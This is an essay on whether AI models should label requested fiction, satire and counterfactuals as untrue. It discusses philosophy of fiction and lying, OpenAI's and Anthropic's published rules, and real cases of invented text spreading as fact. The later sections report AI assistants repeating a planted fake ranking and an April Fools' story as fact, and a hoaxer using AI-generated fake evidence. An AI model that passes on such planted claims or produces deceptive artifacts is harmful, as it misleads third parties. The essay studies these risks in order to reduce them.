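# When an AI model should label requested fiction or counterfactuals as untrue

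## Fiction, counterfactuals and deception: what separates them

People often ask AI language models for untrue text that nobody in the conversation believes, such as short stories, satire, mock news reports, alternate histories and made-up documents for teaching. Some of it later reaches people who never saw the request. A truth label is a statement, in words or in a machine-readable field, that a text is invented, satirical or hypothetical. Labeling every piece of fiction would irritate novelists and teachers with little benefit, but never labeling any would leave some readers with false beliefs. Whoever writes a model's rules therefore has to decide which texts get a label and where it goes. Most of the distinctions needed for that come from philosophical work on fiction, lying and conditionals, much of it decades older than the models.

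A novelist might ask a model for a news-agency report that a real, named bank has failed. The model writes four paragraphs in the usual form, with a dateline, a statement from the regulator, a figure for the deposits withdrawn since Monday and advice for customers. In the novel, a character reads the report on a phone, and no one who has read that far will think the bank has failed. But if someone in the novelist's writing group posts a screenshot of the same four paragraphs, a customer of the bank who sees it has a reason to move money out that afternoon. If enough customers do so, the bank has a real problem.

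### Why a story is not a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it is true. Novelists and actors often make statements they believe are false, but they normally don't intend anyone to believe them. Under this definition, a book labelled as a novel can still be a lie if its author wants readers to conclude that the story really happened and is only presented as fiction.

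This still leaves the question of what novelists are doing, since their sentences look just like assertions. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a New York Times report by Eileen Shanahan, about officials rejecting an idea of President Nixon's on property taxes, with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young officer potters in a Dublin garden in 1916. On Searle's account, people who assert something commit themselves to its being true, to having evidence or reasons for it, and to believing it. (It must also not be obvious already to both parties.) Shanahan takes on these commitments and Murdoch doesn't, although Murdoch's words keep their ordinary meanings. Searle says Murdoch is pretending to assert without trying to deceive anyone, as a player of charades might pretend to be Nixon. Someone who impersonates Nixon to get past the Secret Service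 is also pretending, but with the intent to deceive. Fiction can be pretense without deception because its conventions suspend the usual commitments of assertion.

Searle concluded from this that no property of the wording identifies a text as fiction, because the pretence lies in what the author intends. A work of fiction also doesn't have to be entirely invented. Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle has made a mistake if Sherlock Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, but not if Dr Watson never existed. The bank report is a similar mixture, with a real bank and regulator but an invented failure. A reader who has only the four paragraphs cannot tell which parts are real.

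Later philosophers moved the emphasis from the author to the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) sets out the two best-known versions. For Kendall Walton, a text is fiction if its function is to serve as a prop in a game of make-believe, much as tree stumps serve as bears when children play. For Gregory Currie, the author must intend readers to make-believe the content because they recognise that intention, and any content that is true must be true only by accident. Walton's definition has the problem of counting vividly written histories as fiction, while Currie's has to account for the many true sentences in a historical novel. But Walton's has an advantage for machine-written text because it doesn't require an author with intentions (he allows that natural cracks in a rock could serve as a prop). Whether a language model intends anything is a separate dispute,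 and it need not delay a decision about labels, because the novelist's request already establishes what the report is for.

Currie's condition shows more plainly what goes wrong with the screenshot, because there is no intention for the viewer to recognise. The form of the report makes this worse. Stacie Friend treats fiction and non-fiction as broad genres with features that readers have learned to expect, and readers expect datelines and official statements in news. Derek Matravers holds that a gripping narrative reads the same whether we think it is true, think it is invented or don't know. If he is right, absorbed readers can't tell from the experience of reading that a report is invented. Friend thinks that readers do approach the two genres differently once they know which one they are reading, which is some reason to hope that telling them would help.

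Agreeing on a definition of fiction would not settle whether a reader has been misled. In 1980 the Washington Post ran "Jimmy's World", a story that its reporter, Janet Cooke, had largely made up. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. Harry Deutsch, who defines fiction by the author's inventiveness, counts the story as fiction masquerading as fact. Theories that define fiction by the author's intention can count it as non-fiction, because Cooke meant readers to believe it. Subscribers who believed the story were equally mistaken whichever definition is used.

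### Sincere and performative assertion

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, works with a simpler pair of terms. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, define a sincere assertion as a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both speakers know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay or asks the model to play a role. Honesty norms, in that document, apply only to the sincere kind. (The word has an older use that can confuse. J. L. Austin's "performative" utterances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains, are those by which a speaker does something, such as baptising or congratulating. A requested essay is not performative in that sense.)

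The definition depends on the knowledge both speakers share, which we call the frame. In the bank case, the novelist and the model share it, and so does anyone who reads chapter nine as part of the novel. A later reader, meaning any person or AI system that sees the text without the conversation that produced it, does not. The philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, described storytelling as a cooperative game in which the teller pretends to pass on information and the audience pretends to learn it. A later reader who doesn't know about the pretence will take the information as true.

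The bank report may have misled people without anyone lying. The literature on lying has a similar case. A man who believes that the FBI is tapping his phone tells his accomplice that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow, hoping to mislead the agents. On the traditional definition, he is trying to deceive the agents but does not lie to them, because he is not addressing them. The bank report can do harm with even less ill will. The novelist wanted material for a chapter, the friend who posted the screenshot may have thought the joke was obvious, and the people who forwarded it believed it. Passing on a falsehood in good faith is not lying. However, someone who posted the report as news while knowing it was false would have lied to a general audience, using text that the model supplied.

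The model has not deceived the later reader either, at least by Askell and colleagues' definition of deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The later reader never consented, but the model did not try to create false beliefs in that reader. The model has also been honest with its user, so I think the case for a label cannot rest mainly on honesty towards the user.

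The case for labeling requested fiction or counterfactuals as untrue has to rest on the interests of people outside the conversation, and on how likely the text is to reach them without the context that shows it isn't meant as fact.

### Counterfactuals are claims

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some fact been otherwise. Like fiction, it deals with things that did not occur, but the person who offers one usually sincerely asserts it. Lewis's influential 1973 book *Counterfactuals* begins with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". On Lewis's analysis, roughly, this is true if kangaroos topple over in every possible world where they have no tails and which is otherwise as much like ours as that permits. The same analysis applies to any claim of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". A claim with "might" is weaker.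 "If kangaroos had no tails, they might topple over" denies only that they would stay upright without tails.

The sentence about tailless kangaroos can be right or wrong even if no such kangaroo exists, because the claim depends on what actual kangaroos and gravity are like. Lewis concedes that counterfactuals are "notoriously vague", since speakers rarely specify which resemblances matter most. Two historians who disagree about what would have followed a different election result may be holding different things constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) reports intense criticism of attempts to use similarity to work out whether particular counterfactuals are true, and describes rival analyses built on probabilities or causal models. These disputes are about what makes a counterfactual true, and they give no reason to treat it as fiction.

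Someone who claims that the United States would not have invaded Iraq if Al Gore had won the presidency in 2000 is not claiming that Gore won. But they should give reasons for the claim, and evidence about Gore's advisers or Congress could count against it. If a model makes such a claim, labeling it fiction would misdescribe it and imply that the model need not get it right.

An alternate history written from the inside states falsehoods in the plain past tense. Suppose a model writes an encyclopedia entry from a world where the Spanish Armada landed an army in 1588: "The Treaty of Rochester (1589) gave Spain control of the Channel ports." There was no such treaty, so the sentence is false as written. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) proposed reading such sentences with the prefix "in such-and-such fiction", which may be spoken or left tacit. With the prefix, the sentence about the treaty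 is true. Readers who know the entry is alternate history will supply the prefix themselves, but someone who finds the sentence in a search result won't know to do so.

Counterfactuals are harder than fiction to mistake for fact when copied out of context, because "had" and "would have" are part of the sentence. But in long what-if analyses, writers tend to state the condition once and then switch to the indicative ("Gore takes office in January. The budget passes by May."). A paragraph copied from that part is as easy to mistake for fact as the treaty.

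### Labels, marks and the people involved

A truth label indicates whether content is true. An origin mark, such as a watermark, record or notice, shows that AI produced the text, whether or not the text is true. An accurate AI-written summary of a company's quarterly results might carry an origin mark but would need no truth label. A hoax written by a person would need a truth label, and an origin mark on it would be wrong. If the bank screenshot were labelled "AI-generated", a customer could reasonably suppose that a news agency had used software to write up a real event.

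Truth labels can also be placed outside or inside the piece. A label outside it, such as a line above the report reading "Here is the fictional report for your chapter," is redundant for the user, who already knows the report is fictional, and is lost when anyone copies only the piece. A label inside it, such as a tag in the headline or a closing line, may reach later readers, but the novelist will have to delete it before using the chapter.

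No label can guarantee that a text is sincere or that it is invented. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* recounts Donald Davidson's argument that no conventional sign could ensure that an utterance is a real assertion, because jokers, actors and liars would use the sign too. The same reasoning applies to labels that mark a text as invented. People can put "satire" over an accusation they want readers to believe. They can also crop the label off a mock report, so a missing label is no evidence that a text is true.

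Four parties shape the text or are affected by it. The model maker trains the model and sets its general rules. The application developer, such as a company selling a writing tool built on the model, adds instructions and controls what appears on the screen around the text. The user knows why the text exists and decides where it goes next. The later reader may know nothing beyond the text and cannot instruct the model, but is the one who ends up with the false belief.

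### Six requests

The following six requests, lettered for later reference, differ in how much of the frame survives copying.

In a fairy tale about a fox who learns to read, the talking animals make it clear that the story is fiction, and any excerpt long enough to be worth copying will probably include one of them.

A satirical news item might report that a city council has appointed a pigeon as head of transport, and include invented statistics on commuter satisfaction. Readers will recognise the appointment as a joke but may not realise that the statistics are invented too. Satire usually makes a sincere point through its pretence, and a reader who agrees with the point about the buses may well keep the invented figure as evidence. Lewis gave a similar warning that when people already hold misleading evidence, merely stating some falsehoods is enough to make people believe them.

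(C) Only the request and the novel show that the report of a named bank's failure is fiction, and people would act quickly on such a claim.

(D) The encyclopedia entry comes from a world in which the Armada landed. Most adults would know that the landing didn't happen, but the treaty, its date and its terms are harder to recognize as false. An AI system collecting facts about the sixteenth century could record individual sentences about them as fact.

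(E) An analysis of what would have followed if Gore had won in 2000 is sincere assertion throughout, as long as it keeps the conditional wording. The model is responsible for its quality, as it is for any other historical claim.

(F) A teacher's worksheet includes an invented study abstract reporting a trial of a reading programme on 240 pupils, and students have to find the flaw in the method. The exercise works only if the abstract looks real. The worksheet shows that the abstract is part of an exercise, but on its own the abstract makes false statements about an experiment that nobody ran.

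## Published rules for models, and whom a label is owed to

Several AI developers now publish a model specification, which sets out how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that developers around the world have begun to write these documents with little independent guidance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications both let a model write untrue text when a user asks for it, but for different reasons. The difference matters to the bank's customer in request C, who took no part in the conversation.

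### OpenAI's test: does the user expect the truth?

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models that, by default, they should not mislead users, developers or third parties. The rule, headed "Do not lie", covered deliberate silence as well as untrue statements. It was strict about what a model says in its own voice, so a model would break it even by assuring a user who had cheated on his girlfriend that she was sure to forgive him.

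OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily developers and users can override them. They can never override "root" rules, and they can override "user-level" rules only by explicit instruction. Context alone can override a "guideline", so a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, so somebody had to ask for false answers. A model could not infer from the tone of a conversation that the user wouldn't mind them.

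One of the worked examples is similar to request B, the satirical item about the pigeon. A user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up official statistics. The approved reply gives a sentence attributed to the Ministry of Finance, with unemployment at 2.3% and inflation down by 50%, and then offers to make up more fictional figures. OpenAI explains that this is not lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. However, the word "fictional" appears only in the offer, so anyone who copies just the sentence with the statistics gets no label.

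The rule's wording partly explains why it mentions third parties but is based only on what the user expects. Its clause on withholding concerned information that would change the user's understanding of the truth. Leaving off a label is a kind of withholding, but the satirist understands the statistics equally well without one. Read literally, the rule protected third parties from deliberate deception by a model, but did much less about an unlabelled sentence that reached them by accident. OpenAI may not have intended so fine a distinction, since the example seems mainly meant to stop models refusing harmless jokes.

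A second example suggests that OpenAI expected its usage policies to provide the remaining protection. A developer tells the model to pose as a bot called Fred and to deflect if users ask whether it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI comments that the model should comply with developers without trying to police the truth, but that using its output to mislead others may violate the company's usage policies. The company can enforce those policies by acting against a developer's account, which might deter someone from running a hoax. But it would do little about the novelist's friend, who posted the screenshot without meaning harm and may not have an account.

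The same edition contains a weak precedent for labelling. A user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved reply opens by saying that parts of his leadership could be seen as effective, though not necessarily good in a moral sense, given the millions of deaths his regime caused. It then makes the argument, starting with industrialisation. A refusal counts as a violation. The opening is a moral qualification and doesn't label anything as untrue. Soviet industrialisation did happen, and the reply doesn't present anything as invented. The examples alongside it, a case for limiting buildings to three storeys and a critique of OpenAI itself, have no qualification. The Stalin example does show that OpenAI regarded a short qualification on a contentious piece as compatible with doing what the user asked.

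### The edition of October 2026

OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026, so a policy writer should check the current edition before citing the satire example as the company's view. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice, with user-level principles still open to explicit override. If the ban on lying is still a user-level principle, an explicit request for invented statistics would presumably still succeed.

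According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That concerns the model's own claims and has little bearing on a novelist's fake news report. Two of the other values may be more relevant. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Either could plausibly cover a customer of the bank, but these values are too general to determine whether a model should label anything.

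KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's new rules on context, a model should recognise when something that belongs in a private answer would be out of place in an email or a shared document. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a draft message to her colleagues. OpenAI therefore already expects its models to consider who will read a text besides the person who requested it. This rule protects the user's privacy, whereas a truth label would keep readers from being misled, so the rule doesn't establish that a model owes readers anything. It does weaken the argument that considering later readers is too much to ask of a model.

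Under another context rule that applies directly to labels, a model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. If a novelist asks for an unlabeled copy of one news report, the model should not assume the novelist wants every later report unlabeled too. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so these rules are not good evidence of how ChatGPT will handle a given request.

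### Anthropic's approach: honesty and harm as separate questions

Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) applies its honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so it lets the model decide whether to add a caveat to a persuasive essay it disagrees with. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore probably agree that the satirist's statistics are not dishonest.

The constitution is clearer than OpenAI's 2025 rule about whether a model should help a user deceive somebody else. It treats this as a question of avoiding harm, which the norms on the model's own honesty don't settle. A model could be perfectly honest with a fraudster while drafting the fraudster's letters. The reason not to draft them is the harm to their recipients.

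Askell and colleagues also want the model to avoid producing deceptive artifacts, where an artifact is something the model makes for a user, such as an essay or code. It is unclear whether the bank report is one. If a deceptive artifact is something made to deceive, the report doesn't qualify unless the user wants to start a run on the bank. If it is anything likely to deceive a person who comes across it, the report qualifies, and perhaps so does the teacher's invented study abstract in request F. The narrower reading better fits the constitution's definition of deception as an attempt to create false beliefs. On that reading, the risk that an innocent text will spread by accident is one more harm for the model to weigh.

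The constitution distinguishes "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from people whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. The distinction also seems to fit a later reader, who isn't in the conversation and cannot tell the model to add a label, but whose interests can be a reason to add one. When those interests conflict with a principal's instructions, ethical considerations, which include avoiding harm, should generally count for more than helpfulness, although Askell and colleagues ask for an overall judgment rather than a strict ranking. A serious risk to the bank's customers could therefore outweigh the novelist's preference for a clean copy, but a slight risk that someone will believe a figure about commuters probably could not.

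However, Askell and colleagues also count excessive disclaimers as a fault, and they insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. They also worry about how narrow rules affect a model. For example, a model taught to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might generalise the lesson and come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule that every story needs a label could plausibly have the same effect, though this is a conjecture about training, which a later section discusses.

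However, they accept that firm rules make sense when errors would do serious harm, or when people would exploit the lack of a rule. A firm rule seems much better suited to a realistic invented news story about a named bank than to a fairy tale about a fox.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's text as rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character. Someone with a case like the satirist's could therefore look up a matching example in OpenAI's 2025 edition, but would have to predict how a model under Anthropic's constitution will weigh the case. The OpenAI example covers only an easy case, though, because the user announces the satire and nobody is likely to lose money over the figures.

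### Three positions on later readers

Neither approach fully settles what a model owes to later readers, and at least three positions are defensible. (To say that a model owes something is shorthand here for how its developer should train it to behave.)

The simplest position is that a model should be candid with the person asking and has no further duty to label. The user asked for something untrue, so nobody in the conversation is mistaken. A ghostwriter who drafts a comic monologue doesn't attach a correction for people who might hear a clip of it. The model also has little way of knowing who will read the text later. OpenAI noted in 2025 that a model built into another company's application cannot tell whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, or what that person will see. A duty to every possible reader would also have no obvious limit, since almost any sentence can mislead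 somebody who sees it on its own.

Under this position, the model would write the pigeon and the commuter statistics in request B without a label, much as in OpenAI's example, and most satirists would like that. Someone may repeat the invented satisfaction figure in an argument about buses, which is a real but fairly small harm.

Request C is much harder for this view. The novelist gets four unlabelled paragraphs about a real bank, and candour towards the novelist gives the model no reason to add a label, even if customers would act on the report within the hour. Defenders can reply that a separate rule against causing harm would cover such cases, which is reasonable and roughly Anthropic's view. But defenders who say this concede that people outside the conversation have some claim on what the model writes, and the remaining question is whether a label is a good way to meet that claim.

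A broader position extends the labeling duty to later readers whom the model can foresee. Film-prop companies print "for motion picture use only" on imitation banknotes. Everyone on the set knows the money is fake, so the words are for whoever ends up with a note afterwards. The company doesn't need to know who that will be, only that notes sometimes leave the set and a shopkeeper might take one.

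Two features of language models strengthen the argument. First, the model has the request when it writes, and the request shows that the bank's failure is invented. The people who forward the screenshot don't have the request, so none of them can add an accurate label without investigating. Second, a developer who sets a default is deciding for a system that, according to OpenAI, interacts with hundreds of millions of users, while a human ghostwriter decides about one monologue. A small chance of trouble per report could add up to a lot of trouble. OpenAI's 2025 list of risks included false and damaging information about a person that social media then amplifies. That item was about the model's own mistakes, but a reader who sees only the text cannot tell a mistake from a requested invention.

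This position works well for request C. A realistic report about a named bank could foreseeably get out and cause serious harm, while the novelist can delete a headline tag in a few seconds.

How the position applies to request B is less clear. It is foreseeable that someone will quote the commuter statistics without mentioning the pigeon. But the harm is minor, and a label would spoil the joke for the many readers who would have got it. The sensible version of the position makes the duty depend on the harm and lets the model meet it without a label. The model could make the figure as silly as the appointment, for instance by citing a survey in which 140% of commuters are satisfied.

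The main weakness of the position is that "foreseeable" can be read very broadly. A cautious developer could imagine how nearly any text might confuse someone and end up labelling everything. The position is usable only with a procedure that prevents this, which a later section covers.

A third possibility is to leave labelling to whoever publishes the text. Publishers know their audience and choose where the text appears. They can put "satire" in a masthead, where it covers every article. They can also be held responsible for their mistakes, and some legal duties fall on them. A novelist or editor will remove a label that doesn't suit the finished work, so it may be more efficient to let them decide whether to add one. OpenAI's 2025 comment about not policing the truth is close to this view.

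Leaving labels to the publisher is probably the best of the three answers for request B, because the satirical website's editor knows that the commuter statistics are invented and its readers know what kind of site it is. It also works for request C, as long as the report appears only in the novel. This approach works when the publisher knows that a text is invented and realises that others might not. The screenshot's only publisher, however, is whoever posted it, and it may be that nobody who handled it met both conditions.

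The position also has an awkward consequence when the model itself publishes the text. If a user has an AI agent write the bank report and post it to a public account, the agent is the publisher, or close to it, and the last party that can add a label before strangers see the report. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level rule from the 2026 edition that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that follows this rule should not post an unlabelled report merely because the account looks like a test account.

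The positions conflict less than they first appear to, because they address somewhat different questions. If the model is candid with the user, it has not lied in either request. Leaving labels to publishers is a reasonable default when there is a publisher who knows what the text is. The duty to foreseeable readers matters for the remaining texts, which are likely to circulate without such a publisher and to do real damage if they do. On this view, the case for a label is fairly strong for the bank report and weak for the pigeon.

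### Are labels paternalistic?

Both companies' texts support the objection that labels are paternalistic. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it preferred to make as many rules as possible into guidelines, which context can override, partly to avoid paternalism. Askell and colleagues want the model to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A novelist who asks for a news report and gets one with "FICTIONAL" in the headline might reasonably feel that the model doubts her intelligence or her motives. Labels can also cause practical problems. The teacher's exercise in request F fails if the abstract is labeled as invented, and an extra line can break an application that expects output in a precise format.

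Paternalism, in the usual sense, means interfering with people for their own good. A seat-belt law is paternalistic towards drivers, but a speed limit outside a school is not, because it is there to protect the children. Telling the novelist that the report she has just commissioned is fictional is paternalistic and helps nobody. A label inside the bank report is there to protect the bank's customers. It may still be a nuisance or not worth including, but those are separate objections, and their strength depends on how much protection the label gives. For the fox in request A, a label gives almost none, so even a small nuisance is too much.

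Labels can also be condescending to readers. Part of the pleasure of satire is working out that it is satire, and tagging the pigeon story implies that readers can't. This is a decent argument against labelling request B but a weak one against labelling request C, because the four paragraphs give the reader nothing to work out.

A model can often leave the choice to the user. In the passage of the 2026 edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of what the user would decide as the user's actual decision. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. With the bank report, the model could mention once that the bank is real and that the text could pass for news if it got out, and offer a version with an invented bank or a tag in the headline. Many novelists would happily accept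 the invented bank, which removes most of the danger without a label. But the model's remark is outside the text, so it helps later readers only if the novelist acts on it.

Developers may want to decide in advance whether the model adds labels. A company that sells a writing tool to novelists could reasonably turn them off for its users, and Askell and colleagues ask the model to respect reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. This seems right for fairy tales and most satire. It is less clearly right for realistic reports about named banks, since the company knows no more than the model does about where a particular draft will end up.

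The hardest case is a user who has heard the warning and still wants the label left off. If the label were only for the user's benefit, the model could omit it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, an explicit instruction could override even the default against misleading third parties, leaving the usage policies and the rules about harm to deal with the consequences. But a user cannot waive a protection that exists for somebody else. Refusing the label can only change the model's estimate of the risk. If a novelist explains that the report belongs in chapter nine, an innocent use is more likely, and she may take better care of the draft after the warning, so the model can reasonably give her an unlabeled copy. A hoax is more likely when someone offers no purpose and wants the report to look exactly like a particular agency's copy. The model then has grounds to insist on the label or decline, even if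 it has been candid with the user.

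## How invented text comes to be taken for fact by people and by AI systems

The argument for labelling the bank report depends on a prediction that four paragraphs written for a novel could reach a customer who takes them for news. Invented text has reached people who believed it, though the documented cases are less simple than the hypothetical screenshot. In some, people copied the text without its label, while in others the writer wanted to fool readers and would have deleted any label. AI systems also take in invented text, both when assistants search the web and when developers train models on web pages. A model may learn a false claim from a labelled text even if it can interpret the label correctly.

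### How a text loses its frame

Suppose the model puts "FICTIONAL" in the headline of the bank report, and the novelist posts the whole chapter on a writing site under the book's title. Readers there can see from the label and the title that the report is invented. Someone who pastes only the most alarming paragraph into a group chat removes both, as does someone who shares a screenshot cropped below the headline. The screenshot also has no link that could lead a suspicious viewer back to the book.

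Reposting changes whom a text seems to come from. When a novelist's friend reposts the novelist's text, the friend's followers know only the friend, and if they repost it, their own followers may know nobody involved.

Translation can remove a label that was still intact, or make it hard to understand. "April Fool" means little to a reader in Spain, where people play such jokes on 28 December, and someone who translates the body of an article may leave out the name of the satirical site above it.

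Search engines send people straight to a page, so someone who looks up the bank could land on the chapter without seeing the book's cover. They can still see whose site they are on, but an AI assistant that searches for them often removes that clue too, by restating the claim in its own words. The reporter Thomas Germain makes this point about personal websites in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Visitors to such a site can see that its owner might be biased, he says, but people tend to take an AI answer at face value and rarely click through to the source. For some kinds of search, the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by as much as 70% since it began putting AI answers, called AI Overviews, above its results.

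### The roundabouts of Cwmbran

An April Fools' story from Wales went through several of these steps. In 2020 Ben Black, who runs a community news site, published a story that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. The joke was plausible and carefully made. Cwmbran Life's *Four roundabouts in Cwmbran* (2020) gives the town 33 roundabouts in 12 square kilometres, or 2.75 per square kilometre, against 1.46 for Milton Keynes. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. Black also made up a quotation from a resident.

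According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, Black marked the story as a prank that same afternoon. The next day he found that a larger national news site had copied it without his permission, and he never got the copy removed. Five years later he searched for his old jokes and found that Google's AI Overview included the claim that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. An article from a learner-driver website that had also repeated the story appeared below the overview.

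Accounts differ on when Black labelled the article as a joke. According to Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True*, he updated it to make the joke clear after he discovered Google's mistake. He may have labelled it twice, with a mild rewording in 2020 and the present note at the top in 2025. If the first label was weak, or if the national site had already copied the article by the afternoon, the people who spread the story may never have seen an adequate label.

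Publishing the story with a note at the top would have spoiled the joke, but a line at the end would not have. The national site seems to have been careless rather than dishonest, and a journalist who read to the end and found "April Fool" would probably not have run the story as news. It is less clear that a label would have helped with Google's answer, because the system may have drawn on the driving site's article, which no edit to Black's page could change. The answer included the word "reportedly", so readers could tell that the claim was second-hand, but not that the original was a joke.

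### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay, about 7,000 words long, was written as a memo from June 2028, looking back on how AI had replaced white-collar workers and wrecked consumer spending. In the memo, US unemployment is above 10% and the stock market has fallen 38%. The opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, clearly labels what follows as "a scenario, not a prediction".

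Share prices fell on Monday. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and that American Express, KKR and Blackstone, all named in the essay, also fell. IBM had its worst day since 2000. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

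The essay was only part of the cause. Investors were also worried about trade policy, and software shares had been falling for weeks over fears of what Anthropic's Claude could do. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* calls the essay one catalyst of the sell-off. The sell-off was also not a general crash. Two days after the essay was published, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *People are getting fake news on their phones* that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down less than 2% over the month.

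Lichtenberg feared that the story would be taken as fact as it passed from phone to phone, but he names no investor who mistook it for a report of real events. People who understood that it was a scenario could still have sold because they found it convincing or expected others to sell. The economist Tyler Cowen and the columnist Robert Armstrong both responded to the essay as an argument rather than as fiction. Armstrong disputed its claim about what would happen, objecting that if AI produces a great deal more output, basic accounting requires consumption or investment to rise to match it. The Citrini case therefore looks more like the Gore analysis in request E than like the bank report. A bigger label would probably have changed little, and the word "fiction" would have been inaccurate.

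An excerpt from the memo could still mislead somebody, because most of it is written in the past tense, including the line "By October 2026, the S&P 500 flirted with 8000". In February, readers could tell from the date that this had not happened. Anyone who finds the sentence on its own after October cannot tell from the date or the wording that it began as a guess.

### Accidents and hoaxes

Black and Citrini were both willing for readers to know that the texts were invented, by the afternoon at the latest. People spread an invented text accidentally when they believe it or assume that everyone knows it is invented, and deliberately when they know it is invented and present it as fact. A label inside the text can prevent accidental spread because most people who pass it on have little reason to remove the label, but a hoaxer has good reason to remove it and can do so in a few seconds.

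At the start of January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a food-delivery company. The post described ways in which the company cheated customers and drivers, including a "desperation score" used to set drivers' pay. PR Daily puts its reach at more than 87,000 upvotes and tens of millions of views. When journalists asked for proof, the poster supplied an employee badge and an 18-page "internal" document. As Casey Newton recounts in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, AI had generated the evidence. (The section on watermarks covers how an origin mark can help expose a fake like the badge.)

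Nothing in this case was labeled as fictional. If a model had put a label on each of the 18 pages, the hoaxer would have deleted them all. The model could have helped only by declining to write the document, and it would have needed a reason to be suspicious. The hoaxer may well have told it that the document was for a story.

The post also spread through people who were trying to stop it. Pringle (2026) reports that Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive, shared a screenshot of it while condemning the practices it described. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* quotes Xu denying that the company in the post was DoorDash. His denial was in effect a label added by someone other than the writer, and anyone who saved only the screenshot would have lost it.

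Articles by "Margaux Blanchard" fooled professional editors. *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that the two publications withdrew features by this supposed freelance journalist because the features were probably AI-generated fiction. The byline had appeared in six British and American publications, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*. Wired's feature, about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft, quoted several people who do not seem to exist. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* adds that a request for an unusual method of payment gave the writer away.

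Here too, the writer would have removed any label before submitting the article. Wired couldn't have been relied on to add one, because it was itself a later reader and had only the text and the writer's word to go on. Fact-checkers trying to contact the people quoted would have helped more than any instruction to a model.

Both hoaxes are weak evidence for labelling requested fiction and better evidence for rules about harmful requests and for checking sources. Once a hoax is out, most people who spread it are as innocent as those who forwarded the roundabouts story, but they have no earlier, honest version to find.

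### When an AI assistant is the later reader

In February 2026 Germain, the BBC reporter, tested how easily a hoaxer could fool an AI assistant by posting an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place, ahead of some real reporters, who had agreed to appear, and some invented ones. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists the episode in a database of AI incidents.

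Germain then wrote a BBC article exposing the trick. When another reporter, Katie Notopoulos, published a rival ranking with herself on top, an AI assistant still named Germain as champion. He suspects this was partly because his article repeated the claim on a prominent site, even though it called the claim untrue. That is only a guess about how the systems rank sources. If he is right, a page that denies a claim can make AI systems more likely to repeat it, and a page that labels the claim as invented could do the same.

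The hot-dog page had no label, so the test can't show whether the assistants would have noticed one. It does show that a single page may be enough to mislead an assistant when nobody else has written about the subject. Text not meant to deceive is most at risk of being mistaken for fact when it makes this sort of obscure claim. Germain also found an AI answer about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online. The teacher's invented abstract in request F could look much the same to an assistant if a school posted the worksheet without its instructions.

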